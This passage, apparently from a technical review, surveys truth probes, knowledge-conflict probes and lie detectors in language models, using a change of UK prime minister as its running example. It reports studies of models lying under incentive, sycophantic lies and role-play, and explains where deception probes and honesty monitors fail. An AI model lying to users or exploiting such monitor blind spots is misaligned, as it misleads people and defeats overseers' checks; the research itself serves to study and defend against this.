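Bao and colleagues distinguish "factuality", which is agreement with world knowledge, from "contextual truthfulness", which is agreement with a supplied source. An answer that repeats a false claim from a document meets the second standard but not the first.

In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on short factual statements without any document carried over to three tasks where the prompt supplied the information: multiple-choice science questions, yes-no questions about a passage, and summaries of news articles. Adding solved examples to the prompt usually made the probes more accurate. The direction that separates true from false in plain statements therefore also helps to separate faithful answers from unfaithful ones.

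However, the tests don't show whether the probes track what the passage says or what is true when the two disagree. Science passages are mostly accurate, so the answer that matches the passage is usually the right one. The news summaries come closer to separating the two, because a false summary can describe an event the model has never encountered and include details that the article lacks, but the articles themselves weren't false.

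BoolQ, the 2019 benchmark that supplies the yes-no questions, could provide better cases because Jiang and colleagues found that many of its answers are outdated. When an answer changed before a newer model's training cutoff, the passage supports the old answer while the model may have stored the new one. Scoring both answers with and without the passage would show whether the probe follows the passage or the model's stored knowledge.

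Bao and colleagues also put wrong answers to other questions in the prompt. With five solved exam questions, the results were almost the same whether the last three solutions were wrong or all five were right. This is compatible with Schouten and colleagues' finding that irrelevant text moves scores, because the two studies measured different things. If irrelevant text raised every score by the same amount, $E_1$ would be large, but AUROC would not change because it measures only how the scores rank right and wrong answers.

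### Claims that flip during a conversation

A conversation can reverse that ranking. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained logistic regression on yes-no questions such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. They used Gemma 3 27B and read the activation while the model processed the answer "Yes" or "No", so they could score both answers whatever the model itself would have chosen. They then asked questions at different points in longer conversations and calculated a margin:

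$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i,a_i^+) - \phi(q_i,a_i^-)\big]$$

Here $\phi$ is the probe's score before the logistic function, $a_i^+$ is the right answer to question $q_i$, and $a_i^-$ is the wrong one. A question adds 3 to the margin if the right answer scores 2 and the wrong one scores −1, and subtracts 3 if those scores are swapped.

In the first conversation, a user said it was "opposite day" and asked for the opposite of every real answer. Two example questions with reversed answers followed. The margin for unrelated science questions turned negative, so the probe now scored most wrong answers as more factual than right ones. The model's accuracy on general questions fell from 99% to 12%. The probe had apparently learned to detect the appropriate answer, which is normally the factual one.

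To reduce this problem, the team added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training set, so the probe had to find a direction that still worked during the game. They then replayed scripted conversations as though Gemma had taken part in them. In one, the model talks about its own consciousness, and in another it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god.

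The margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same throughout, but it became negative for questions about the conversation's topic. The model's answers followed a similar pattern. After the chakra conversation, it got 95% of general questions right but none of those about chakras, down from 78% before. The chakra result is more useful than the consciousness one because the right answers about consciousness are open to dispute. Lampinen and colleagues got similar results when they held the consciousness conversation with Gemma instead of replaying a script.

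In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious. After a few turns, the scores swung back and forth depending on which side the model was playing.

Stories changed the scores much less than the role-play did. When the conversation was a request for a science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun, followed by the story, the scores for questions about it hardly changed. A story about a conscious language model also named Gemma had a somewhat larger effect.

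The flips were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter version. They appeared about a third of the way through the layers, where a probe could first detect factuality, and persisted through the later layers. Probes trained with CCS also usually did worse than chance on questions about the topic of a long conversation, and sometimes failed even on general questions.

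The study covered only a few conversations, none of which included a news report or a search result. It does show that training a probe to withstand one misleading prompt doesn't protect it against others.

### A frozen probe after a follow-up message

A score can also change when the prompt adds no information. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model's first answer to a trivia question was right, then kept the probe fixed while the user sent a follow-up. In some follow-ups the user only asked again or agreed, while in others the user named a right or wrong answer.

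For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score rose sharply when the model repeated a wrong answer, which should not happen if the probe measures truth. The table shows the average change in score for answers that were wrong both times, on questions the probe had not been trained on.

| Model | User asked again | User agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.32 | +0.32 |
| Llama-3-8B | +0.20 | +0.12 |
| Qwen2-7B | +0.07 | +0.02 |
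| Qwen2.5-14B | −0.10 | +0.12 |
| Mistral-7B and Phi-4 | Negative | Negative |

The effect is clear only in the first two models. For Qwen2.5-7B, the score also rose when the model switched to a right answer and fell when the model abandoned one. Tran concludes that in this model the probe follows the answer the model keeps.

The published averages suggest a simpler description, that wrong answers caught up with right ones when the user asked again. On the questions used to train the probe, its average score rose by 0.38 for wrong answers and by 0.15 across all 200 answers. Since 81 of the answers were wrong, scores for right answers must have barely changed. Wrong answers perhaps gained because an answer that already appears earlier in the prompt looks more like a right one. After misleading follow-ups, the probe's AUROC for correctness fell from 0.85 to 0.65.

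Repetition could cause the same problem with documents. If a probe scores claims higher when they have already appeared in the prompt, an article that quotes a false claim to reject it might raise that claim's score.

Tran also tested search results, but measured only their effect on answers. For questions that a model had answered wrongly twice, a keyword search supplied one sentence from a related document. Sentences that contained the right answer corrected 67% to 76% of the errors across four models, while those that didn't corrected 2% to 12%. On questions that the models had been getting right, sentences without the answer cut accuracy from 100% to between 30% and 78%. For the running example, this suggests that a search result should name Starmer as prime minister, since an article about Downing Street that leaves out his name could make the model less accurate.

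### Does the model update its belief?

A rise in the Starmer claim's score after an article has two main interpretations. The model may be treating the article as evidence about the world (the belief-update reading), or it may be representing what is true in the situation the text describes or for the role the model is playing (the text-relative reading).

Models keep track of the situations a text describes. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) trained probes on the activations of models processing short texts to recover facts such as whether a door was locked or a chest contained a key. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, decoded who had which job from sentences such as "Greg is a nurse." The decoded facts still matched the text when an injected instruction made the model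 answer unfaithfully. These facts are true only within the texts. The probes aren't the same as a truth direction, but Bao and colleagues' results suggest that truth within a text and truth about the real world share at least part of one.

Removing the article and measuring the score again can't distinguish between the readings. The prompt doesn't change the weights, so any belief update lasts only while the article is in the prompt, and the score returns exactly to its earlier value on either reading.

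A better test varies how trustworthy the text is. Let $\Lambda$ be how many times more likely a report is to appear if its claim is true than if it is false. A reader who updates by Bayes' rule adds its logarithm to the log-odds of the claim:

$$z_{\text{after}} = z_{\text{before}} + \ln \Lambda$$

Suppose the model initially gives the Starmer claim a probability of 2%, or $z = -3.9$. A reliable newspaper with $\Lambda = 1{,}000$ adds 6.9 to $z$ and raises the probability to 95%. A satirical website with $\Lambda = 2$ adds 0.7 and raises it to only 4%. If the probe score reflects only what the text asserts, both articles should raise it by about the same amount. Probe scores aren't calibrated probabilities, so the test is whether the newspaper raises the score more than the satirical website does, not whether the scores match these figures.

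The existing results favour the text-relative reading for role-play. In the scripted argument about consciousness, the scores reversed as the model changed sides, and it's hard to see what evidence could have changed its belief each time. Lampinen and colleagues also favour the role-play explanation. Tran cites another example, a 2026 study by Sarkar and colleagues in which one model's assertion shifted another model's representation of whether a proposition was true. That result fits both readings, because the second model could have treated the assertion as evidence.

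The weak effect of stories is harder to interpret. It rules out the simplest text-relative reading, in which anything the prompt describes counts as true. But a model that updates its beliefs from what it reads would ignore fiction, and so would a model playing an author who has just written a story and is now answering a factual question. Neither reading explains the effects of random letters and of repeating the question, so any test has to control for them.

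The co-occurrence account of Ravfogel and colleagues predicts that a model that has memorized Sunak as prime minister will treat the rest of an accurate July 2024 report as less likely to be true, because the news conflicts with what it memorized. But their one-layer model cannot learn a new attribute from the prompt, so it is weak evidence about larger models, which clearly can.

### A news article in the prompt

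For a model with a December 2023 cutoff, the two readings predict these scores for "Keir Starmer is the UK prime minister":

| Text before the claim | Belief update | Truth within the text |
|---|---|---|
| None | Low | Low |
| Newspaper report that Starmer took office on 5 July 2024 | High | High |
| The same report on a satirical website | Low | High |
| The same report as an extract from a novel | Low | High if the claim is about the novel |
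| The newspaper report, then a request to answer as someone in 2023 | Low, as the claim was false then | Low |
| The newspaper report, then a request to judge the real world without assuming the report is true | Fairly high | Low |

The satirical version and the final row can distinguish between the readings, but the ordinary newspaper report, which is the most common case in a deployed system, cannot. A person who believes a report still believes it when asked to judge the matter independently, whereas a score that depended on the text's standpoint should drop back towards its original level.

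The claim that Sunak is prime minister needs to be measured separately. A report that Starmer "replaced" Sunak contradicts it directly, but a report that only mentions "Prime Minister Keir Starmer" contradicts it only if the model also uses the fact that one person holds the office at a time. Schouten and colleagues' results suggest that a truth score can reflect inferences like this, but less strongly than it should. The dated claim that Sunak was prime minister in May 2023 should keep its high score in both cases, as the general science questions did in Lampinen and colleagues' conversations.

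A swapped article can control for the effects of repetition and of simply adding text. Write one version in which Starmer replaces Sunak and another in which Sunak replaces Starmer, with the same words otherwise. Both mention both men equally often. If $z$ is the score before the logistic function, calculate

$$A = \big[z(\text{Starmer}) - z(\text{Sunak})\big]_{\text{real}} - \big[z(\text{Starmer}) - z(\text{Sunak})\big]_{\text{swapped}}$$

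A probe that responds only to names and topics gives an $A$ near zero. A positive average $A$ over many offices would show that the scores follow what the articles report. Text in the prompt can change the direction of the truth vector, so the researcher should also check that the probe still separates ordinary true and false statements after each article.

Even a probe that followed documents perfectly could score a false claim as true, because documents go out of date too. A search today might return an article from August 2024 that calls Starmer prime minister. That was true then, but Andy Burnham now holds the office. The article's date, rather than the training cutoff, would then determine how outdated the score was.

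## Can a probe detect that a document and the model's memory disagree?

After a model reads an article about the July 2024 election, a high truth score for "Keir Starmer is the UK prime minister" could come from the article, the weights or both. A conflict probe instead predicts whether text in the prompt contradicts what the model would have answered without it. In tests with mostly invented contradictions, conflict probes were right about 80% to 98% of the time. There are no reported results from these tests for facts that really changed after training, so we can only infer how well the probes would work on them.

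### What the label means

Let $a_M$ be the answer that a model gives to a question from memory, and $a_D$ the answer in a document. The conflict label is

$$y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_D \text{ contradicts } a_M \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The label for a disagreement probe depends only on the document and the model, not on the state of the world at some date, as a truth probe's label does. The election article contradicts the memory of a model whose training text ends in December 2023, but not that of a model trained on text up to 2025, so a researcher has to label the article differently for each model.

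Finding $a_M$ takes some care. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) points out that an answer given with the document visible isn't a pure memory answer. *Task Matters* (2025) counts an answer as the model's belief only if the model gives it under every variation of the prompt and rejects the alternatives. That rule could exclude many offices whose holder has changed, since Hossain and colleagues found that the wording of a prompt can determine which of two holders stored in the same weights the model names.

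A probe trained only on supporting and contradicting documents also has no category that fits an article about Tarnwick Robotics, the imaginary company, because the model has no stored answer for the article to support or contradict.

### A signal in the middle layers

In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) first recorded models' answers without any document. They then asked each question twice more, once with a passage supporting the model's answer and once with a passage supporting a different answer. At each layer, they trained a logistic regression probe on the last token's activation to distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

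The main dataset was NQSwap, which replaces the answer in a passage with another name. Two others, Macnoise and ConflictQA, contain other kinds of constructed counterevidence. On NQSwap, the probe for Llama3-8B was no better than guessing in the early layers. Its accuracy rose above chance around layer 8 and peaked at about 90% around layer 14, where AUROC also peaked. If examples with and without a conflict are equally common, 90% accuracy implies an AUROC of at least 0.80, or about 0.97 if the scores in each group follow bell curves of the same width.

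*Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (Zhao, Devoto and colleagues, 2024) measured AUROC in Llama2-7B and Gemma2-9B and also found the strongest signal in the middle layers.

The residual-stream study also trained a probe to predict which source the model would use when the document and the model's memory disagreed. This signal peaked at layer 16, two layers after the conflict signal. The researchers conclude that the model chooses a source after detecting the conflict. But the gap is small, and a probe's peak shows where information is easiest to read, which may not be where the model uses it.

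The steering study gives better evidence that activations in these layers affect the choice. The team used a sparse autoencoder to find features whose activity differed according to the source the model used. To favour memory, they subtracted features associated with the document, $z^-$, and added features associated with memory, $z^+$:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\big[g(z^+) - g(z^-)\big]$$

Here $g$ converts features back into an activation and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. For Llama3-8B, the method edited activations in layers 13 to 16. It controlled the choice of source about 10% better than earlier ways of editing activations.

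A probe trained to detect which source the model used may not work when the sources agree. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that tests built on contradictions mix up where an answer came from with how the model resolved a conflict. If the article and the weights both support Starmer, the answer could come from either, but a training set made only of contradictions has no such cases.

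A disagreement can also arise partway through an answer. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) trains a probe that classifies each token, as the model generates it, as showing no conflict or one of three kinds of conflict. A similar probe might detect when a model reasoning about a new article recalls the previous office-holder.

### Checking one sentence at a time

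*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) uses a conflict probe in retrieval-augmented generation, where a model answers using documents found by a search. The system, ProbeRAG, splits each document into single-fact sentences and discards those that seem irrelevant to the question. It then runs each remaining sentence through the model separately and applies the probe.

The probe was trained on MQuAKE, a model-editing dataset, with original facts labelled as agreeing with the model's memory and edited facts as conflicting with it. Its accuracy was 96.5% to 98.4% on held-out MQuAKE pairs, depending on the model, and 79.6% to 88.8% on three question-answering benchmarks.

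This conflict probe is close to a truth probe, because the model reads each sentence without the rest of the document and editing a fact often turns a true statement into a false one. An ordinary truth probe might also detect conflicts if it scored each sentence before the model read the whole article. In a model with a December 2023 cutoff, a low score for the sentence naming Starmer would indicate a likely disagreement with the model's memory.

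Accuracy in a balanced test can be misleading if conflicts are rare in use. Suppose that 5% of retrieved sentences conflict with memory and that a probe classifies 87% of both kinds correctly. The share of its alarms that are real is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.87}{0.05 \times 0.87 + 0.95 \times 0.13} \approx 0.26$$

so about three in four would be false alarms.

ProbeRAG also trains the model to pay more attention to the sentences that the probe flags, which assumes that the document should override the model's memory. On a part of the ConFiQA benchmark whose passages contain several false statements, the share of Llama 3.1's answers that exactly matched the expected answer rose from 22.5% to 87.7%. The expected answers are those that agree with the passage, so this improvement partly comes from repeating false statements. The same training would help if the document were a correct report about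 Starmer, but would do harm if it were an outdated article.

### Large shifts and changing roles

How far a document moves the model's activation can reflect something other than conflict, so measuring this distance may be a simpler test than a probe but an unreliable one. In *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, Yeh and Li (2026) gave three large models documents that were relevant, misleadingly similar to the question, or random, and compared the final-layer activations with those for the question alone. Random documents caused large shifts, while relevant ones usually caused small shifts.

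The large shifts coincided with refusals to answer. On TriviaQA questions that Gemma3-27B could answer unaided, the instruction-tuned version declined to answer 97.6% of the time after seeing a random document, compared with 3.8% for the base version.

Yeh and Li interpret the small shifts as a sign that relevant documents often fail to influence the model enough. But with a relevant document, the instruction-tuned Gemma correctly answered 65.2% of the "hard" questions, all of which it had failed without one. A document can evidently change an answer without moving the activation far. The plots also show only the two directions with the most variation, so they could miss a smaller conflict signal.

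The same attention head can promote the model's memory with one prompt and the prompt's text with another. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) studied conflicts about capital cities and treated some heads as promoting memory and others as promoting the text. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that these roles can reverse. In Gemma-2b, disabling one head in layer 9 raised the probability of the prompt's answer by 0.13 when the prompt contained a single false sentence, but lowered it by 0.17 when the prompt contained a coherent false passage. Two of the four most influential heads reversed like this.

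Combining interventions didn't reliably help. With coherent passages, adjusting the three best components raised the probability of the memorized answer from 0.03 to 0.24, but adjusting ten raised it to only 0.14. These results concern attention heads rather than conflict probes, but they suggest that a source-choice probe trained on one-sentence swaps needs testing on realistic articles.

### Which source wins?

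The wording of the task can affect a model's answer more than the strength of its memory does. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five models a false sentence and measured how often they adopted its answer. The questions came from PopQA, a dataset of mostly stable facts such as who directed a film.

| Model | Sentence alone | After the model had given its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
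|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |

When told to use only the document, all five followed it essentially every time. The last column comes from a smaller set of 100 questions, so small differences from the other columns may not mean much.

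The paper describes three "regimes": a document on its own, a document competing with an answer the model has already given, and an instruction that settles which source to use. Jeripity Venkata argues that the quality of the document matters most in the first regime and the strength of the model's memory matters most in the second. The first claim rests mainly on earlier studies. The evidence for the second is that Llama, after committing to its own answer, adopted the document's false answer for 85% of the most obscure subjects but only 54% of the most famous ones.

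When the prompt only reminded Llama of its previous answer, it abandoned 83% of its wrong answers and 57% of its right ones. A model may treat outdated answers more like right ones, because it may have learned them from many articles that were accurate when written.

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 models by giving them statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asking for Poland's capital. Larger models tended to answer from memory rather than from the prompt, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and reliance on memory across six kinds of fact. In 17 of the models, reliance on memory was also greater for countries that are mentioned more often, but this effect disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B.

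Small changes to the prompt often had larger effects. Rewording the question changed one model's rate of relying on memory by 95 percentage points. Replacing the false sentence with a coherent passage raised the probability of the prompt's answer in all 31 models. Adding unrelated text about plant cells raised that probability in some models and lowered it in others. A result from one prompt format is therefore weak evidence of which source a model will generally favour.

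### How often and how consistently

Jeripity Venkata separates two properties of a memory: how often the model saw the fact, called strength, and how consistently the training text stated it, called uniqueness. They can vary independently:

| | Usually one answer in the training text | Several answers over time |
|---|---|---|
| Seen often | The founder who has always led a famous company | The UK prime minister |
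| Seen rarely | The founder who has always led a small firm | The coach of a minor football club |

Facts that changed before the cutoff belong in the right-hand column. A fact that changed only after the cutoff can belong in either column. If a founder led a company until 2024, a model with a December 2023 cutoff may have seen only one answer to the question of who leads the company.

The PopQA experiment used the number of Wikipedia page views as a proxy for strength and the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry as a proxy for inconsistency. The two were almost uncorrelated ($r = -0.002$), and only page views predicted resistance to the false sentence. But the facts were mostly stable, and the edit counts covered everything about the subject, not just the fact being tested, so the result doesn't show what happens when the fact itself has had several answers.

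*DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu et al., 2024) counted how many times each fact had been edited. All three models tested were less likely to adopt a swapped answer from a passage when the fact had been edited several times. For Llama 2, the rates were 61% for these facts and 78% for static ones. The number of edits was also a better predictor than the subject's popularity of how far a passage shifted the model's answers.

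Fierro and colleagues' *MULAN* found the opposite, that changeable facts were easier to override. *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs* (Dey, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) reproduced both results and then applied each study's method to the other's data. The *MULAN* result held under both methods, but the *DYNAMICQA* result held only partly.

The labels may explain some of the disagreement. Of the 2,495 "temporal" facts in *DYNAMICQA*, 1,369 had only two recorded edits, which could be corrections or synonyms rather than real changes, and some questions asked who directed a film, which doesn't normally change. *MULAN* chose relations that do change, but its prompts asked the model to "imagine" a different answer, and a model can do that without treating the answer as an update. Dey and colleagues conclude that it is still unclear whether a document can reliably resolve conflicts about changing facts.

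### Invented swaps and real updates

Most of this research uses false documents. In an example from an earlier study, a passage says that the fashion designer Mary Quant guards the gates of heaven. A probe could label this passage a conflict because the name doesn't fit the rest of the text, without detecting any disagreement with a stored answer.

A report that Starmer has replaced Sunak is true and plausible, and it carries a date. Unlike the sentence about Poland and London, it is also compatible with what the model learned about 2023. If the model represents the report as a change of office, it might therefore show a weaker conflict signal than it does for a swap, even though the answer it gives when no date is specified is out of date.

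Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, used real passages to correct models' wrong answers. When one model answered that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, for example, they gave it a passage identifying the illness as cholera. Across six datasets, Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B kept their original wrong answers in 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. On average, Llama2-7B gave the right answer 77% of the time and a different wrong answer 21% of the time.

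The models were more likely to keep a wrong answer if it also appeared in the passage. This could matter for real updates, because a report about a new office-holder often names the previous one. But the study selected questions that models got wrong for any reason, including questions about facts that did not change after training, such as Tesla's illness.

Some benchmarks cover facts that change over time. *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict* (2025) introduces two, Temporal Wiki and Unified Clark, and reports that models have difficulty with such facts and with conflicts between context and memory. *ViAdminShift* (2026) is based on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform and uses passages that were true as of their dates. It tests whether a model with knowledge of the reform can also work out its consequences for individual wards.

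Researchers could use material like this to test conflict probes. They could train a probe on swapped answers, then apply it to two kinds of news report from after the cutoff, one in which an office changes hands and one in which the holder wins re-election. The reports should have similar dates and wording. The result would help show what the probe had learned:

| What the probe detects | Report of a new holder | Report of a re-election |
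|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with memory | High | Low |
| A name that doesn't fit the passage | Low | Low |
| A date after the cutoff | High | High |

### Which side is right?

Even a perfect conflict probe would not show whether to trust the document. For a model that remembers Sunak as prime minister, its readings in August 2024 would be:

| Document | Conflict with memory? | Correct about August 2024? |
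|---|---|---|
| A report that Starmer took office in July | Yes | Yes |
| An invented report that someone else took office | Yes | No |
| A 2023 article that calls Sunak the prime minister | No | No |
| An invented report that Sunak won the July election | No | No |

The probe would flag the accurate report and miss two documents that support the wrong answer. On a newer model whose memory has Starmer as prime minister, the probe would give the opposite readings for the first and third documents, although the documents are the same. To choose between the two reports of a new prime minister, someone would need other evidence, such as who published each one and whether other sources confirm it.

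## What can an honesty monitor conclude when facts have changed?

An honesty monitor can find signs that a model is asserting something it doesn't believe, but the model's activations don't reveal whether what it believes is still true. In August 2024, a model with a December 2023 cutoff that still names Rishi Sunak as the UK prime minister is honest and should pass. If it names Keir Starmer because it has just read a news report, it should pass too, but a truth probe that follows the model's stored knowledge could flag the answer as a lie.

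None of the studies here tested a monitor on facts that changed after training, and two of the datasets avoid or remove most such cases by design. The studies provide direct evidence about honesty and deception in general, but any conclusion about changed facts is an inference from that evidence.

### Three tools and four cases

Three kinds of tool could serve as an honesty monitor, and they measure different things:

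- A truth probe scores whether the model represents the content of an assertion as true.
- A deception probe looks for signs that the model is trying to mislead someone. Researchers train it on activations from honest and deceptive behaviour, instead of on true and false sentences.
- An uncertainty detector estimates how sure the model is, for example by asking the same question several times and comparing the answers. It can help to catch hallucinations, the false statements that a model makes up when it lacks the information.

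For the model with the December 2023 cutoff, each tool should report the following in August 2024 if it works as intended:

| Case | Example | Accurate? | Honest? | Truth probe | Deception probe | Uncertainty detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest stale answer | Names Sunak from memory | No | Yes | High score | No alarm | Usually no alarm |
| Honest answer from a new document | Names Starmer after reading a report | Yes | Yes | High if the score follows the report, low if it follows memory | No alarm | No alarm if the report is clear |
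| Lie that matches the present | Believes Sunak holds the office, names Starmer to mislead | Yes | No | Low score | Alarm | Often no alarm |
| Ordinary lie | Says that Lyon is the capital of France | No | No | Low score | Alarm | Often no alarm |

An honest but outdated answer should not set off any of the tools, because the model isn't lying and is probably confident. Elbadry and colleagues found that confidence measures were close to chance at identifying changed facts. An uncertainty detector is more likely to help with new subjects, such as the imaginary company Tarnwick Robotics, where the model has to guess.

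A lie can happen to be true if the facts have changed since training. Suppose a model has an incentive to hide who the prime minister is. It believes the answer is Sunak, so it names the leader of the opposition, who has taken office since the training text ended. The model would give the same answer honestly after reading the news, and a truth probe that follows memory gives both answers a low score. Only the deception probe is designed to distinguish the lie from the honest answer. Measuring uncertainty doesn't help here, since a model that is sure of an answer can give the same false one every time.

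### Measuring honesty apart from accuracy

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measured honesty by comparing what a model states under pressure with what it states when it has no reason to lie. Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The test has four steps:

1. Give the model a prompt that creates an incentive to misstate the fact, and record its statement $S$.
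2. Ask about the same fact three times in neutral prompts to find its belief $B$. For yes-no facts, ask two more questions that approach the fact indirectly.
3. Have a language model convert all the answers into comparable values. If the neutral answers are inconsistent or show a lack of knowledge, record "no belief".
4. Compare $S$ with $B$ to measure honesty, and $B$ with the correct value $T$ to measure accuracy.

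The model lies when its assertion $S$ differs from its belief $B$. Evasive answers and "no belief" cases don't count as lies. Accuracy here describes the model's belief, while the table of cases above describes its assertion.

These definitions have an odd consequence for yes-no questions about changed facts. If only two answers are possible and the model's belief is wrong, every lie is accurate:

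$$B \neq T \ \text{ and } \ S \neq B \quad\Rightarrow\quad S = T$$

The outdated model believes that Sunak is still prime minister, so if it is asked whether he is and lies, it gives the right answer. If it answered 100 such questions about offices that have changed hands, it would get them all wrong by being honest, but would get 30 right if it lied on 30 of them. Scoring honesty by checking answers against current facts would therefore give the more dishonest model a higher score.

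Even for ordinary facts, a model with more accurate beliefs can be less honest. Among 27 models, those trained with more computation had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest ($-0.60$). Among the ten models that Ren and colleagues list, the share of examples on which a model lied ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. These models all date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. A later training cutoff would correct many stale answers, but the correlations give no reason to expect that it would also make a model lie less.

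### Which belief counts?

A researcher testing a lie detector needs to know what the model believed when it generated a statement, which is harder to establish when facts have changed.

If the training text contains both an old answer and a new one, the model's neutral answers may depend on the question's wording, as Hossain and colleagues found for office-holders. MASK would then record "no belief" and could not count anything the model said about that office as a lie. This rule is cautious, but it could exclude many facts that changed shortly before the cutoff.

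A model may or may not accept what a document in its prompt says. Ren and colleagues avoided prompts that claim "new evidence" because these could change the model's belief instead of tempting it to lie. They also tried to keep the examples within the years that the training text covers. One of the benchmark's six types of prompt gives the model facts privately while encouraging it to tell the user something else. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) reports that this type has no neutral questions, because the prompt already contains all the facts. Omitting these questions works if the facts are specific to the situation and the model has no memory of them. It would be risky for a news report that contradicts stored knowledge, since the model might not believe the report.

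von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, fixed the belief by a rule. A model's "default belief" is what it says consistently as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie, which they checked by sampling five answers to each question. A lie is any statement that contradicts the default belief, even if the model is playing a character who would say it. Their reason is practical, as a user gets the same false information either way.

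For retrieved news, the rule's result depends on whether the five neutral prompts used to measure the default belief include the news report. If they leave it out, the default belief is that Sunak is prime minister, and the rule counts an honest answer naming Starmer as a lie, whereas it counts the same answer as honest if they include it. Including the report seems right for a deployed assistant that answers from documents, although the model could then be repeating a report that it doesn't represent as true.

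von Klinski and colleagues also discarded every question on which the assistant's default answer was wrong. They wanted to know whether probes can recover knowledge that a model clearly has, so this made sense, but it removes all honest stale answers and all lies that match the present.

The labels also contain errors. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, the automatic pipeline agreed with them 86.4% of the time. That much disagreement is tolerable when a third of the statements are lies, but lies may be much rarer in ordinary use. If 10 of 10,000 assertions are lies and 1% of the labels are wrong, there are 100 wrong labels, ten times the number of lies.

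### How well do deception probes work?

According to Jayabahu's *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, and the probes reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on held-out strategic deception.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) shows how such training can work. The model produces the same factual statement after being told to pretend to be an honest person and after being told to pretend to be a deceptive one. Because the statement doesn't change, the probe has to rely on the difference between the instructions. The paper concludes that its probes detect intent rather than particular content. If so, they should be less likely than truth probes to raise a false alarm when a model honestly reports news that contradicts its memory.

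But a label for the instruction is only a substitute for a label for lying. Let $d_h$ be the share of answers on which the model lies when told to be honest, and $d_d$ the share when told to be deceptive. With equal numbers of each instruction, Jayabahu notes, the two labels agree at a rate of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-d_h)+d_d\big]$$

If a model lied 5% of the time under the honest instruction and 60% under the deceptive one (invented numbers), using the instruction as the label for lying would mislabel 22.5% of replies. In one control, Jayabahu inserted replies that stated no answer, so none could be a lie. Probes could still distinguish the two instructions, so a high AUROC for classifying the instruction doesn't prove that a probe detects lies.

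Newer tests have found many failures. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), which builds on a 2025 collection of many types of lie called Liars' Bench, notes that detectors often fail when moved from one type to another, especially when the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie. An extreme example would be a model asserting something it believes is false but that has become true since training, because the assertion is accurate and nothing in the transcript need look suspicious.

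*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested whether probes track what is true or what a listener would expect. It placed true and false statements after an instruction to pretend to be dishonest, so that false statements would be expected. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth worked on the other four, but did poorly on statements that followed this instruction and on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear.

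Von Klinski and colleagues found a similar problem with role-play. They had three models, the largest of them Llama 3.3 70B, answer questions as ordinary assistants and as 15 characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from *1984*. The models wrote all 8,916 answers themselves. In the basic test, a probe could succeed by recognizing the character's instructions, because false answers appeared only after those instructions. The researchers therefore also placed the assistant's true answer after the character's instructions. Many of the eight published probes they tried then failed to distinguish it from the character's false answer.

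To find out why, they built three datasets in which truth runs against something that usually accompanies it:

- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the model becomes more likely to give another one.
- **A character's belief.** The instructions give the model a character who privately believes something false, such as that $7 \times 6 = 13$, without requiring it to say so.
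- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The right answer ignores the format, "(13)", while the wrong one follows it, "[11]".

Each of the eight probes failed at least one of these tests. The team trained a new probe on elementary facts and on answers that conflict with instructions. It passed all three tests and did best overall.

A monitor whose probe tracks something other than honesty could still be right in the most common case, where a retrieved report is true and the model repeats it. The same probe could be wrong in other cases. A report about the election makes "Starmer" a more likely answer, so a probe that tracks likelihood would clear a model that honestly names him. It would also clear a false name taken from an invented report. If the prompt tells the model to answer only from the document, a probe that tracks compliance would clear both answers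 too, and would flag a model that names Sunak because it honestly doesn't believe the report.

### Why a probe misreads a new kind of context

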